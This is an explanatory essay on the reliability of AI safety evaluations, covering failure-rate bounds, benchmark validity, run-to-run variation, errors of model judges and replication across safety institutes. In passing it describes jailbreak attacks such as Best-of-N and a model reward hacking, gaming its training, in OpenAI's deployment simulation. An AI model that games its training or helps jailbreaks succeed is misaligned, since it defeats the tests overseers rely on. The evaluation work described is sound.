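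None of these rules is wrong in itself. A determined attacker can keep trying, so it may suit that threat to count an attack as successful if any of many tries works, provided the number of tries is realistic. For an ordinary user who asks once, the rate per response is more relevant. Testers can often resolve the ambiguity with little effort by publishing the rule and the result of every attempt, so that others can calculate whichever rate they need.

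### What does a score of zero show?

When failures are rare, a test may find none. Suppose that a chatbot passes all 300 prompts in a test, and that the prompts are independent draws from a stated population. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is 0.99%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives roughly the same bound. Kaur gives upper bounds of 0.57% for no failures in 520 prompts and 0.14% for none in 2,100.

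The table shows Kaur's figures for how many independent prompts a test needs. The middle column gives the number that keeps the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%. The last column gives the number at which a clean result increases tenfold the odds that the true rate is only half the rate in the first column.

| True failure rate | Prompts for less than a 5% chance of a clean result | Prompts for a tenfold shift in the odds |
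|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur assumes that no one can feasibly run more than 100,000 trials, which would rule out the bottom row. A developer could probably send a model half a million prompts, but writing that many independent prompts would be much harder.

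The 200 prompts in the fraud test are not independent. They cover 50 goals, each worded in four ways, and a chatbot that refuses one wording will often refuse the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With four wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2.5, so the 200 prompts count as about 80 independent ones. If a later version of the chatbot passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would be nearly 4%, rather than the 1.5% that 200 independent prompts would give. This adjustment is rough, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the grouping for the exact bound.

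More prompts reduce the uncertainty from sampling, but they don't make the sample representative. Kaur points out that a model's failures might all come from a kind of request that is very common in use but almost absent from the test. Without some assumption about how the test prompts relate to requests in use, finding no failures on any number of test prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. More prompts of the same kind also don't show that the model would refuse the same requests if they were reworded. Evaluators need new wordings and new kinds of attack to test that.

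Better tests can also be more efficient than bigger ones. Kaur imagines a campaign by skilled testers that would get a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If the campaign failed against a model, the odds that the model is safe would be multiplied by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence, if unsafe models gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of the safe models too, its failure would be only weak evidence of safety. These rates are invented. To estimate real ones, a developer would need to try its testers on models already known to be unsafe or safe. Kaur says that laboratories often have suitable unsafe models but almost never report the results of such trials.

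### Does the score measure safety?

A precise estimate can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 "harmful" prompts from the study mentioned above, which were supposed to break AI companies' rules. Some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. The original study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce the policy, but that rate reflects the prompts more than the models.

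The review by Yu and colleagues suggests that weak links between tests and real harm are common. Of the 210 benchmarks, 68% used a single message and reply, so they would miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Only 38% had definitions based on an established framework, regulation or standard, and 34% included a statement of the risks they left out. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the counts as indicative. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models in general, also found widespread gaps in validity.

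Single-message tests can be adequate for a hazard that needs only one answer, such as a ready-made scam email. But it is misleading for a developer to present the result as a measure of safety in general.

If two tests measure the same thing, they should at least rank models in a similar order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked this with 13 open models and five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. On the four benchmarks that score from 0 to 1, the average unsafe score ranged from 0.20 to 0.97, partly because their judges applied very different standards. The average correlation between the benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. A model's privacy rank in one benchmark correlated more strongly with its rank on other hazards in that benchmark than with its privacy rank in other benchmarks. The same was true of political campaigning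 and hate. The analysis is exploratory, but it suggests that the meaning of a "privacy score" is much less settled than that of a "fraud score".

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement on a larger scale, across 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked models differently. This doesn't prove that any of them is invalid, since "bias" or "refusal" can reasonably mean several things. More worryingly, accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests, so a model could improve on it by reasoning better without becoming less biased. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score companies publish for new commercial models.

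The format of the questions can also affect the score. On most of the tests for which Gringras compared formats, switching the same questions from multiple choice to open answers changed the average score by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Part of the change probably comes from the marking, since an automatic rule marked the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open ones. A buyer who sees only the final percentage can't tell how much of it is due to the format.

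### Do scores predict what happens after release?

Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in these replies and later compared the rates with those in real use. For comparison, they also examined OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

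Among the misbehaviours that both methods covered and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. Predictions from the difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance. This fits the argument about populations, since both methods used real prompts but only the simulation used a representative sample.

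Predicting the actual rate was harder. Across 60 predictions, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some misbehaviours are far more common than others, and any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was for a form of reward hacking, in which a model games its training instead of doing the task as intended. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they may be able to fix.

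OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red teaming. This seems right, because a random sample of ordinary conversations will contain few or no attempts at a rare, catastrophic misuse. Developers still need difficult prompts to study those attempts, but they shouldn't read the resulting percentage as a forecast.

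These results also measure misbehaviour, not harm. Yu and colleagues show the difference by roughly estimating what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized chatbot service. They multiply a test failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that try to trick the model into such failures, the chance that a failure leads to legal action, the number of queries per year and the typical damages, and get about $10,000 a year. The test supplies one of the five factors, and an error in any of the others would change the estimate just as much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

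### When a narrow score is enough

A score can be useful without predicting total harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decision that the test should inform. The testers then describe the threat, work out which abilities would make a critical difference to an attacker, and agree, before seeing any results, on a threshold at which those abilities become dangerous. The threshold should be reasonably easy to measure and closely tied to the threat, and experts should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it. The paper bases this advice on experience with cybersecurity tests and notes that nobody has yet validated it experimentally.

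In the fraud test, for example, the developer might decide in advance to delay the release if the chatbot produces a usable scam message for more than 10% of the 200 prompts. A result of 12% would then be a good reason to wait, even though nobody knows how often real scammers would succeed, because the developer has seen the chatbot write 24 usable scam messages. A result of 8% would be weaker support for a release. It would show that the chatbot stayed under the limit on these prompts, but the developer would still need some reason to think that real scammers will ask for similar things in similar ways.

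## Does the same test on the same model give the same score twice?

A developer that would release a chatbot if it scored 8% on a safety test, but not if it scored 12%, is assuming that a second run would give about the same score. The second score is usually a little different. How much it differs depends on where the randomness comes from and how many prompts it affects, and a developer can measure this by running the test again.

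### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation comes from randomness in how a chatbot writes. Its language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should get the same answer every time.

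The same test on the same model often gives different scores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes sending an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

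The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. One user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and this changes the rest of the answer.

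Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test, the new method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this fix as an option, but it still slows them down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), SGLang's developers cut the slowdown from about 62% to 34%. But *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server's output fell by 56% when a single request in a batch needed the fix, and suggests that this may be why people mostly use it for debugging and verification. A newer method in *CoRun* (2026) gives exact repeats with 15% to 324% more output than the earlier approach.

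Answers can also vary for reasons other than batch size. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes how requests sent one at a time can still get different answers when the server reuses stored calculations from an earlier request. It also cites a study in which changing only the software that ran the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. That kind of difference is systematic, so repeating the test on the same software won't average it out.

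Evaluators who run an open model on their own machines can therefore repeat a test almost exactly, if they accept the slowdown and control the cache. Those who use a company's hosted service depend on the company to make this possible.

But a test that gives the same result every time can hide how often a model fails. If a chatbot would help with a certain scam in half of its answers, a fully deterministic test gets the same answer every time and records a failure rate of either 0% or 100%. Testing at temperature zero can also change the failure rate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that one open model, GPT-OSS 20B, failed in about 8% of its answers at temperature zero but only about 3% at 0.8. If users get the model at a higher temperature, the more repeatable setting gives the wrong rate.

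Agents have more opportunities to vary because each step affects what they see next. A tool may also respond more slowly on one run than another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. These tasks measure ability rather than safety, but tests of harmful agent behaviour run in much the same way. Each combination's highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help, as the standard deviation between runs (their typical distance from the average) was still 1.0 to 1.8 points.

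### How much should a score vary?

For a fixed set of prompts, the expected variation follows from a short formula. Suppose a test has n prompts, prompt i has a chance p_i of producing a failure each time, and the tester collects K independent answers to each prompt. The variance of the overall failure rate is then

Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / (K n²)

and its square root is the standard deviation. The term p_i(1 − p_i) is largest when a prompt fails half the time, and it is zero when a prompt always passes or always fails.

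Two chatbots can have the same average score but differ in how much their scores vary between runs. For example, on a test of 200 prompts with one answer to each, chatbot A might fail half the time on 20 prompts and never on the others, while chatbot B always fails on 10 prompts and never on the others. Both have an average score of 5%, and B scores exactly 5% on every run. A's score has a variance of 20 × 0.25 / 200², or 0.000125, so its standard deviation is about 1.1 points, and two runs will differ by less than about 3.1 points 95% of the time.

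The tester needs two runs to distinguish A from B. The tester counts the prompts whose result changed between runs, halves that number, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts. About 10 prompts will change for A, which gives √5 / 200, or 1.1 points again.

In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that build web applications, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at temperature zero. By the same calculation, this implies a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points for the overall score, because many of the switches cancel out. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the formula treats tasks as independent and tasks from the same project seem to fail together. In one project, the pass rate went from 30% to 0%.

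So far, the 200 prompts have been fixed. A developer who wants to estimate the failure rate on a wider population of requests also has to account for the variation from sampling the prompts. If the n prompts are a random sample and each gets one answer, the total variance is p(1 − p) / n, where p is the average failure rate. With a 5% average failure rate and 200 prompts, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points for both chatbots. With K answers per prompt, the total variance is the variance of the p_i between prompts divided by n, plus the average of p_i(1 − p_i) divided by nK.

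| Standard deviation, in percentage points | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts again, one answer each | 1.1 | 0 |
| Same prompts again, ten answers each | 0.4 | 0 |
| New random prompts, one answer each | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| New random prompts, ten answers each | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Collecting ten answers per prompt makes A's score a more precise estimate for the population, but it doesn't improve B's. A tester who treated B's 2,000 answers as coming from 2,000 independent prompts would calculate a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. If the tester used 2,000 different prompts once each, the standard deviation would actually be 0.5 points for both chatbots. So when the number of answers is fixed and the aim is to estimate an average, it is better to add new prompts than to repeat old ones. Repeats are still useful because good prompts take time to write,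 and because they show which prompts a chatbot fails only some of the time.

Related prompts widen the error bars further. The fraud test's 200 prompts counted as only about 80 independent ones, because each of the 50 goals came in four wordings. At a failure rate of 5%, this raises the total standard deviation from 1.5 to 2.4 points. Averaging the four results for each goal, then basing the error bar on how much the 50 averages differ, is a simple way to account for this. The correction covers how much the score depends on which goals were chosen. It isn't needed for the variation between reruns of the same prompts, as long as the answers are independent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which measures how much coding agents vary, cites Miller (2024) for the standard statistics on error bars in language-model evaluations.

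Variation between runs can also decide whether a model meets a release limit. Suppose that the chatbot in the fraud test fails half the time on 48 of the 200 prompts and never on the rest, so its true failure rate is 12%, and that the developer will delay the release if the measured rate is above 10%. A single run has about a 16% chance of meeting the limit. If the developer ran the test five times and reported the best result, the chance would be about 57%. If it committed beforehand to averaging ten runs, the chance would be well under 0.1%. Repeating the test therefore protects against a lucky result only if the developer sets the number of runs in advance and reports them all.

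### Failures that a short test misses

In a February 2026 paper, Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. The short test took three answers to each prompt at temperature zero. The long test took 100 answers at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the long test.

The companion paper from April, Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports that 81.7% of prompt and model combinations had no failures in three answers. Many of these combinations could still fail occasionally. A prompt with a 5% chance of failure per answer passes three times in a row 86% of the time, but 100 times in a row only 0.6% of the time. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 answers. Even with 50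 answers, the estimate for any single prompt is rough. If the true failure rate is 10%, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 4 percentage points.

The expected failure rate is the same with three answers per prompt as with 100, although three give a less precise estimate, so Broadwater goes too far in concluding that short tests systematically underestimate the risk. In the April paper, the average failure rate was already 14.4% on the short test, and 31.9% for the worst model. More answers do increase the number of prompts seen to fail at least once, which matters to a developer looking for weak spots and to an attacker who can keep trying.

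The most striking comparison in the February paper has the same problem. Two models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B, scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 on the short test, but had failure rates of 19.5% and 7.8% on the long one. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the short test gave half credit to answers that did not clearly refuse but contained nothing harmful. Applying the same rule to the long test gives scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. The remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the number of answers can't explain it. The two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the marking.

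### How many runs are enough?

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores vary across repeated runs of a test in which one model plays the user over several turns, another responds and a third judges the conversation. They ran the test ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios, scoring each from 0 to 100, and checked how far the average of fewer runs typically was from the average of all ten. For models with their safety training intact, the gap was 8.3 points with one run and 0.9 points with nine. Scores settled faster for copies they had altered to remove the ability to refuse, with a gap below 2 points from three runs onwards. The researchers concluded that ten runs were enough to bring scores within roughly one point.

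However, the reference average includes the same runs, so the error looks too small. If M is the average of all ten runs and x is the run left out, the average of the other nine is M + (M − x) / 9. The gap with nine runs is therefore always one ninth of the gap with one run, here 8.3 / 9, or about 0.9 points. Ten random numbers would show the same ninefold improvement. The true error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so nine runs reduce it only threefold. A gap of 8.3 points with one run implies a typical error of about 2.8 points with ten.

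The conclusion may still hold, because these gaps are for individual scenarios. If the eight scenarios vary independently and by similar amounts, averaging over them brings the error back down to about one point. A larger test with 36 scenarios provides more direct evidence. The overall scores of two models had standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 points between runs, so the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 to 1.6 points. This is precise enough to confirm most of the differences of 6 to 14 points that Gautam and colleagues found between two families of models, but not the 1.4-point difference between the two largest models in one family.

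Detecting a smaller difference takes many more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites a power analysis of the 500 programming tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain takes about 36.

A single run is weak evidence of which of two closely matched models is better. In *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran four models of similar size 50 times on four ability tests. For some pairs, a single run had up to a 42% chance of reversing the order of their averages, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These reversals are less serious than they sound, because the averages of close pairs differ so little. On one mathematics test, two models whose averages were 0.1 points apart swapped places 40% of the time.

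### Does the judge give the same marks again?

A model that judges answers is subject to the same randomness as the model it judges. Testers can measure the judge's randomness separately by saving the answers and having the judge mark them again.

Some judges give almost the same scores when they grade the same answers again. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini grade answers from five models, in two kinds of conversation, three times for safety on a scale from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of the average grade across the three gradings ranged from 0.004 to 0.066. In one kind of conversation, the models' averages ranged from about 2.1 to 4.2, so the judge's randomness had almost no effect on the comparison between models.

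Individual grades can change between runs even when the average is stable. If a tenth of 1,000 grades moved up or down by one point at random, the average would typically change by only about 0.01. These changes are harmless for an overall score, but they matter when a developer investigates individual failures or counts only the most severe ones. When Gautam and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the same conversations again, about 4% of the cases it had first rated critical or high were rated low or passing.

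The judge's share of the variation differs between tests. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and tools, reports standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points for two models over three complete runs. When the judge marked fixed records of the agents' work three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. The judge may therefore have caused much of the variation, though three runs give only a rough estimate and the agents' settings differed between the two experiments. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, five runs of one agent had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index. About 60% of the variance came from formal checks of whether the agent had completed the task, rather than from the judge.

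Testers can reduce a judge's randomness by having it mark each answer several times and using the average score or the majority verdict. A rule that searches for fixed phrases always gives the same verdict on the same answer, though that verdict can be wrong.

### What do developers report?

Developers already repeat some of their tests. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that the coding scores in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are averages over five trials unless the card states otherwise. The standard deviation of a five-run average is less than half that of a single run, but averaging does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

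Safety results also need to be reported with their variation between runs, especially when a card describes two models as similar. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model's refusal rate on harmful tasks for coding and computer-use agents as "comparable to recent Claude models". A reader needs the number of tasks, the number of runs and the spread between runs to know how much the models' rates could differ.

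The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI updated in September 2026, warns that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. This sensible warning would be more useful with an upper bound on the failure rate. Like the bounds Kaur calculated, it should depend on the number of independent prompts, so that a developer can't tighten it much by repeating the same few prompts thousands of times.

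### What repeats cost

Jaquith wanted metrics to be cheap to gather, and chatbot tests usually are. Broadwater estimates that testing a small model on 225 prompts costs about $0.06 with three answers per prompt and $0.95 with 50, including the cost of judging. Each answer and its marking take about 1,800 tokens. At these prices, evaluators have little excuse for running a short test only once. Larger models cost more per token, but the number of tokens is still modest.

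Conversations with a simulated user take more tokens. Gautam and colleagues' test used an average of 422,000 tokens per run, so ten runs take about 4.2 million. The model under test accounted for 48% of the tokens, the simulated user for 34% and the judge for 18%, so marking the same conversations again takes far fewer tokens than holding new ones. Using GPT-5 as both the simulated user and the judge raised the total by about 80%.

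Repeating a test costs much more when it uses long agent tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 attempts, or about 426,000 tokens per attempt, more than 200 times as many as one of Broadwater's chatbot answers. A single run of all 500 tasks takes about 213 million tokens. At an assumed flat price of $1 per million tokens, one run would cost about $213, and the 36 runs needed to detect a one-point gain would cost about $7,700 for each system. A large developer can easily afford that for one important test, but perhaps not for every test on every trial version of a model. A university group or a small regulator may struggle to afford even one such test.

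Testers can save money by doing more repeat runs on the tasks whose results vary. In *AgentLens*, 15 of the 32 test cases passed in all five runs, one failed in all five, and the other 16 gave mixed results. A developer could run every task a few times, then spend the rest of its budget on the tasks with mixed results. It would have to average the results within each task before averaging across tasks, or the tasks with more runs would count too heavily. This method works better for common failures than for rare ones. If an agent takes a harmful step in one of every 50 runs of a task, it has about a 90% chance of passing the first five, so the task would usually look stable and get no further runs.

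## Do different evaluators get the same score?

A regulator that doubts a developer's score can run the test itself. Suppose it sends the fraud test's 200 prompts to the same chatbot, but writes its own code and chooses its own judge, and gets 18% instead of the developer's 12%. The gap may come partly from chance and partly from differences in the judge and the rest of the test setup. Repeating the test would average out chance, but not the effects of the judge and setup. The judge's effect is easier to calculate because it follows from a short formula.

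### How a judge's mistakes change the score

A judge can miss a real failure or flag a harmless response. Let a be the true failure rate. If the judge catches a share TPR of the real failures (its true positive rate), they add TPR × a to the score. The other 1 − a of the responses are harmless, and if the judge wrongly flags a share FPR of them (its false positive rate), they add FPR × (1 − a). As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, this gives

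expected score = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful responses to 2% of prompts, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 3% of harmless responses. Out of 10,000 responses, 200 are harmful and the judge catches 180 of them. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Its 474 flags give a score of 4.7%, more than twice the true rate, and 62% of them are false alarms. The judge still classifies 96.9% of responses correctly, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee an accurate score when harmful responses are rare.

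Now suppose the developer halves the true failure rate to 1%. The score falls only to 3.9%, so the improvement looks smaller than it is. The newer version still scores better because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected score here is (4.74 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 2%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. A tester who estimated the false positive rate at 2% instead of 3% would get a corrected score of 3.1%, and one who estimated it at 4% would get 0.9%. People would have to check about 1,100 harmless responses to measure a false positive rate of 3% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

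The corrected failure rate can also be impossible. If the judge happened to flag only 2.5% of the responses, the corrected rate would be −0.6%, and the tester could conclude only that the true rate is too low for this judge to measure. A weak judge also makes the corrected score less precise, because the correction divides the random error by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If those rates are 60% and 40%, the random error becomes five times as large. If they are equal, the judge flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate, and no correction can recover the true failure rate.

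### When a judge is harder on one system

A judge's error rates measured on one chatbot may be wrong for another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two equally unsafe systems get scores 14 points apart, even though the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge's error rates below follow from the other figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
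| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share of real failures caught | 76% | 90% |
| Share of harmless responses flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

Something like this has happened. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that two judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. Attacks can also cause such errors. Some add nonsense strings to a request, which may make the model give a garbled answer that the judge then flags. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method, which researchers rarely do.

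### How often are judges wrong about attacks?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) examines judges' mistakes on human-labelled responses. The researchers gave four open models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, both plainly and with four attack methods. People then rated 6,642 of the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 3 or above counting as harmful.

The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges from earlier work. They used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%.

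The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack, and it also varied by topic and from one request to the next. On plain requests, HarmBench's own judge correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Making a judge stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. In random pairs of one harmful and one harmless response from Llama-3.1-8B, the JailJudge judge gave the harmful one the higher score between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

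These figures come from responses that are harder to judge than those in a typical safety test, so they don't show that judges are this bad on a typical test. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged, and 78% of those turned out to be harmless. The sample therefore leaves out most plain refusals, which are common and easy to judge, and consists largely of responses that StrongREJECT had misjudged. A false positive rate from this sample would be far too high to use in the correction formula. The paper also provides little evidence about missed failures, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed.

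False alarms inflate success rates most when one flag in many attempts is enough to count as a success. If a judge has a 1% chance of flagging each harmless response, independently of the others, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one out of 100. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, had the highest success rate of all the attacks in one comparison. When the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct, Best-of-N dropped to last place. They recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first.

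Multiplying the score by the judge's precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the failures the judge missed. In the example with 10,000 responses, the precision is 180 / 474, or 38%, so the corrected score is 1.8%, slightly below the true 2%.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. The three judges with accuracies of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time about responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would have been about as accurate on these responses as on the rest. For some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

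The researchers also selected the 41 requests that judges handled best, and average accuracy on these rose to 70%. Scores on this set should be easier to reproduce, but the set covers a narrower range of harms. If subtle propaganda is hard to judge, for example, leaving it out makes the test more consistent but less valid as a measure of overall safety.

### Does the judge use the tester's definition?

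Testers usually give a judge a written definition of what counts as unsafe. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) checked whether 13 judges follow such definitions. In the main tests, the judges classified users' requests, and leaving out the definition changed average accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. The pattern was similar when they classified chatbots' responses.

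They then changed the definition of "safe". In one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. In another, even neutral information about a sensitive topic was unsafe. On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but they changed only about 5% on average.

Safety training most likely gave the judges a fixed standard for what is unsafe, which a written definition only partly overrides. Difficulty understanding the new rules doesn't fully explain the changes they missed. When Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same prompts into "1" and "2" by the same rules, they made more than twice as many of the required changes. Most of the judges also easily applied an absurd definition under which only ball sports were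 unsafe.

A bank and a school with different definitions may therefore get much the same scores if they use the same judge. Two evaluators may also get different scores from the same definition because they use different judges. Comparing a judge's scores with human labels won't reveal this problem if the labels follow the usual idea of safety. A tester with an unusual policy should check the judge on cases where that policy and the usual one give different answers.

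The order in which a tester presents material to the judge can also change the score. In *How Safe is Your Safety Metric?*, Fandina, Choshen and colleagues (2024) gave lists of 16 requests and their responses to a judge based on GPT-4o. The judge rated about 80% of the lists safe when the least harmful items came first, 40% when the order was random and 1% when the most harmful items came first. Newer judges may be less sensitive to order, but testers can easily check this by shuffling the material.

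### What happened when several institutes ran the same test?

In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), government institutes from the US, UK and Singapore tested the open model Llama-3.1 405B to find out how well evaluators agree. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore initially got 89.9%, while the final scores for the UK and the US were 94.8% and 96.4%. The institutes compared their code and the model's answers, and found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

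Debugging could not resolve the differences in scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to check how readily a model makes up an answer. The US institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. Singapore and the UK gave it only basic instructions, and it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in the UK's. All three scores are valid, but they estimate different target quantities because the model had different amounts of help. A developer that wants to know the most a model can do would prefer the US institute's approach, while a fair comparison between companies might need the same instructions for every model.

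The network's later exercises covered safety. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents, with two models attempting 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, so this part of the exercise is better evidence of agreement between judges than between laboratories.

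Human annotators and two model judges marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a harmful task but paused to ask the user a question, humans marked it as a fail, while some judges marked it as a pass. The correction used for Best-of-N, which multiplies the failure rate by the judge's precision, would lower the judges' failure rates here and move them further from the human figures.

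The human annotators also disagreed with each other, much as analysts do about CVSS scores. For example, it was unclear whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some annotators forced unclear cases into "pass" or "fail", while others preferred "not applicable", which removed those cases from the comparison with the judges.

### Two institutes, three models

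*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to an independent check of a safety score. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested the same three models on 12 office and customer-service tasks, six from each institute. The agents had to do ordinary work, such as sending a meeting summary to a business partner, without revealing confidential information. Each institute built its own test software and ran every task ten times per model. The table shows the percentage of runs that met every safety criterion, and the percentage that also met every criterion for doing the job correctly.

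| Tasks | Model | Fully safe, Singapore's runs | Fully safe, Korea's runs | Safe and correct, Singapore's runs | Safe and correct, Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 51.7 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Singapore's six | B | 100.0 | 98.3 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore's six | C | 55.0 | 47.5 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
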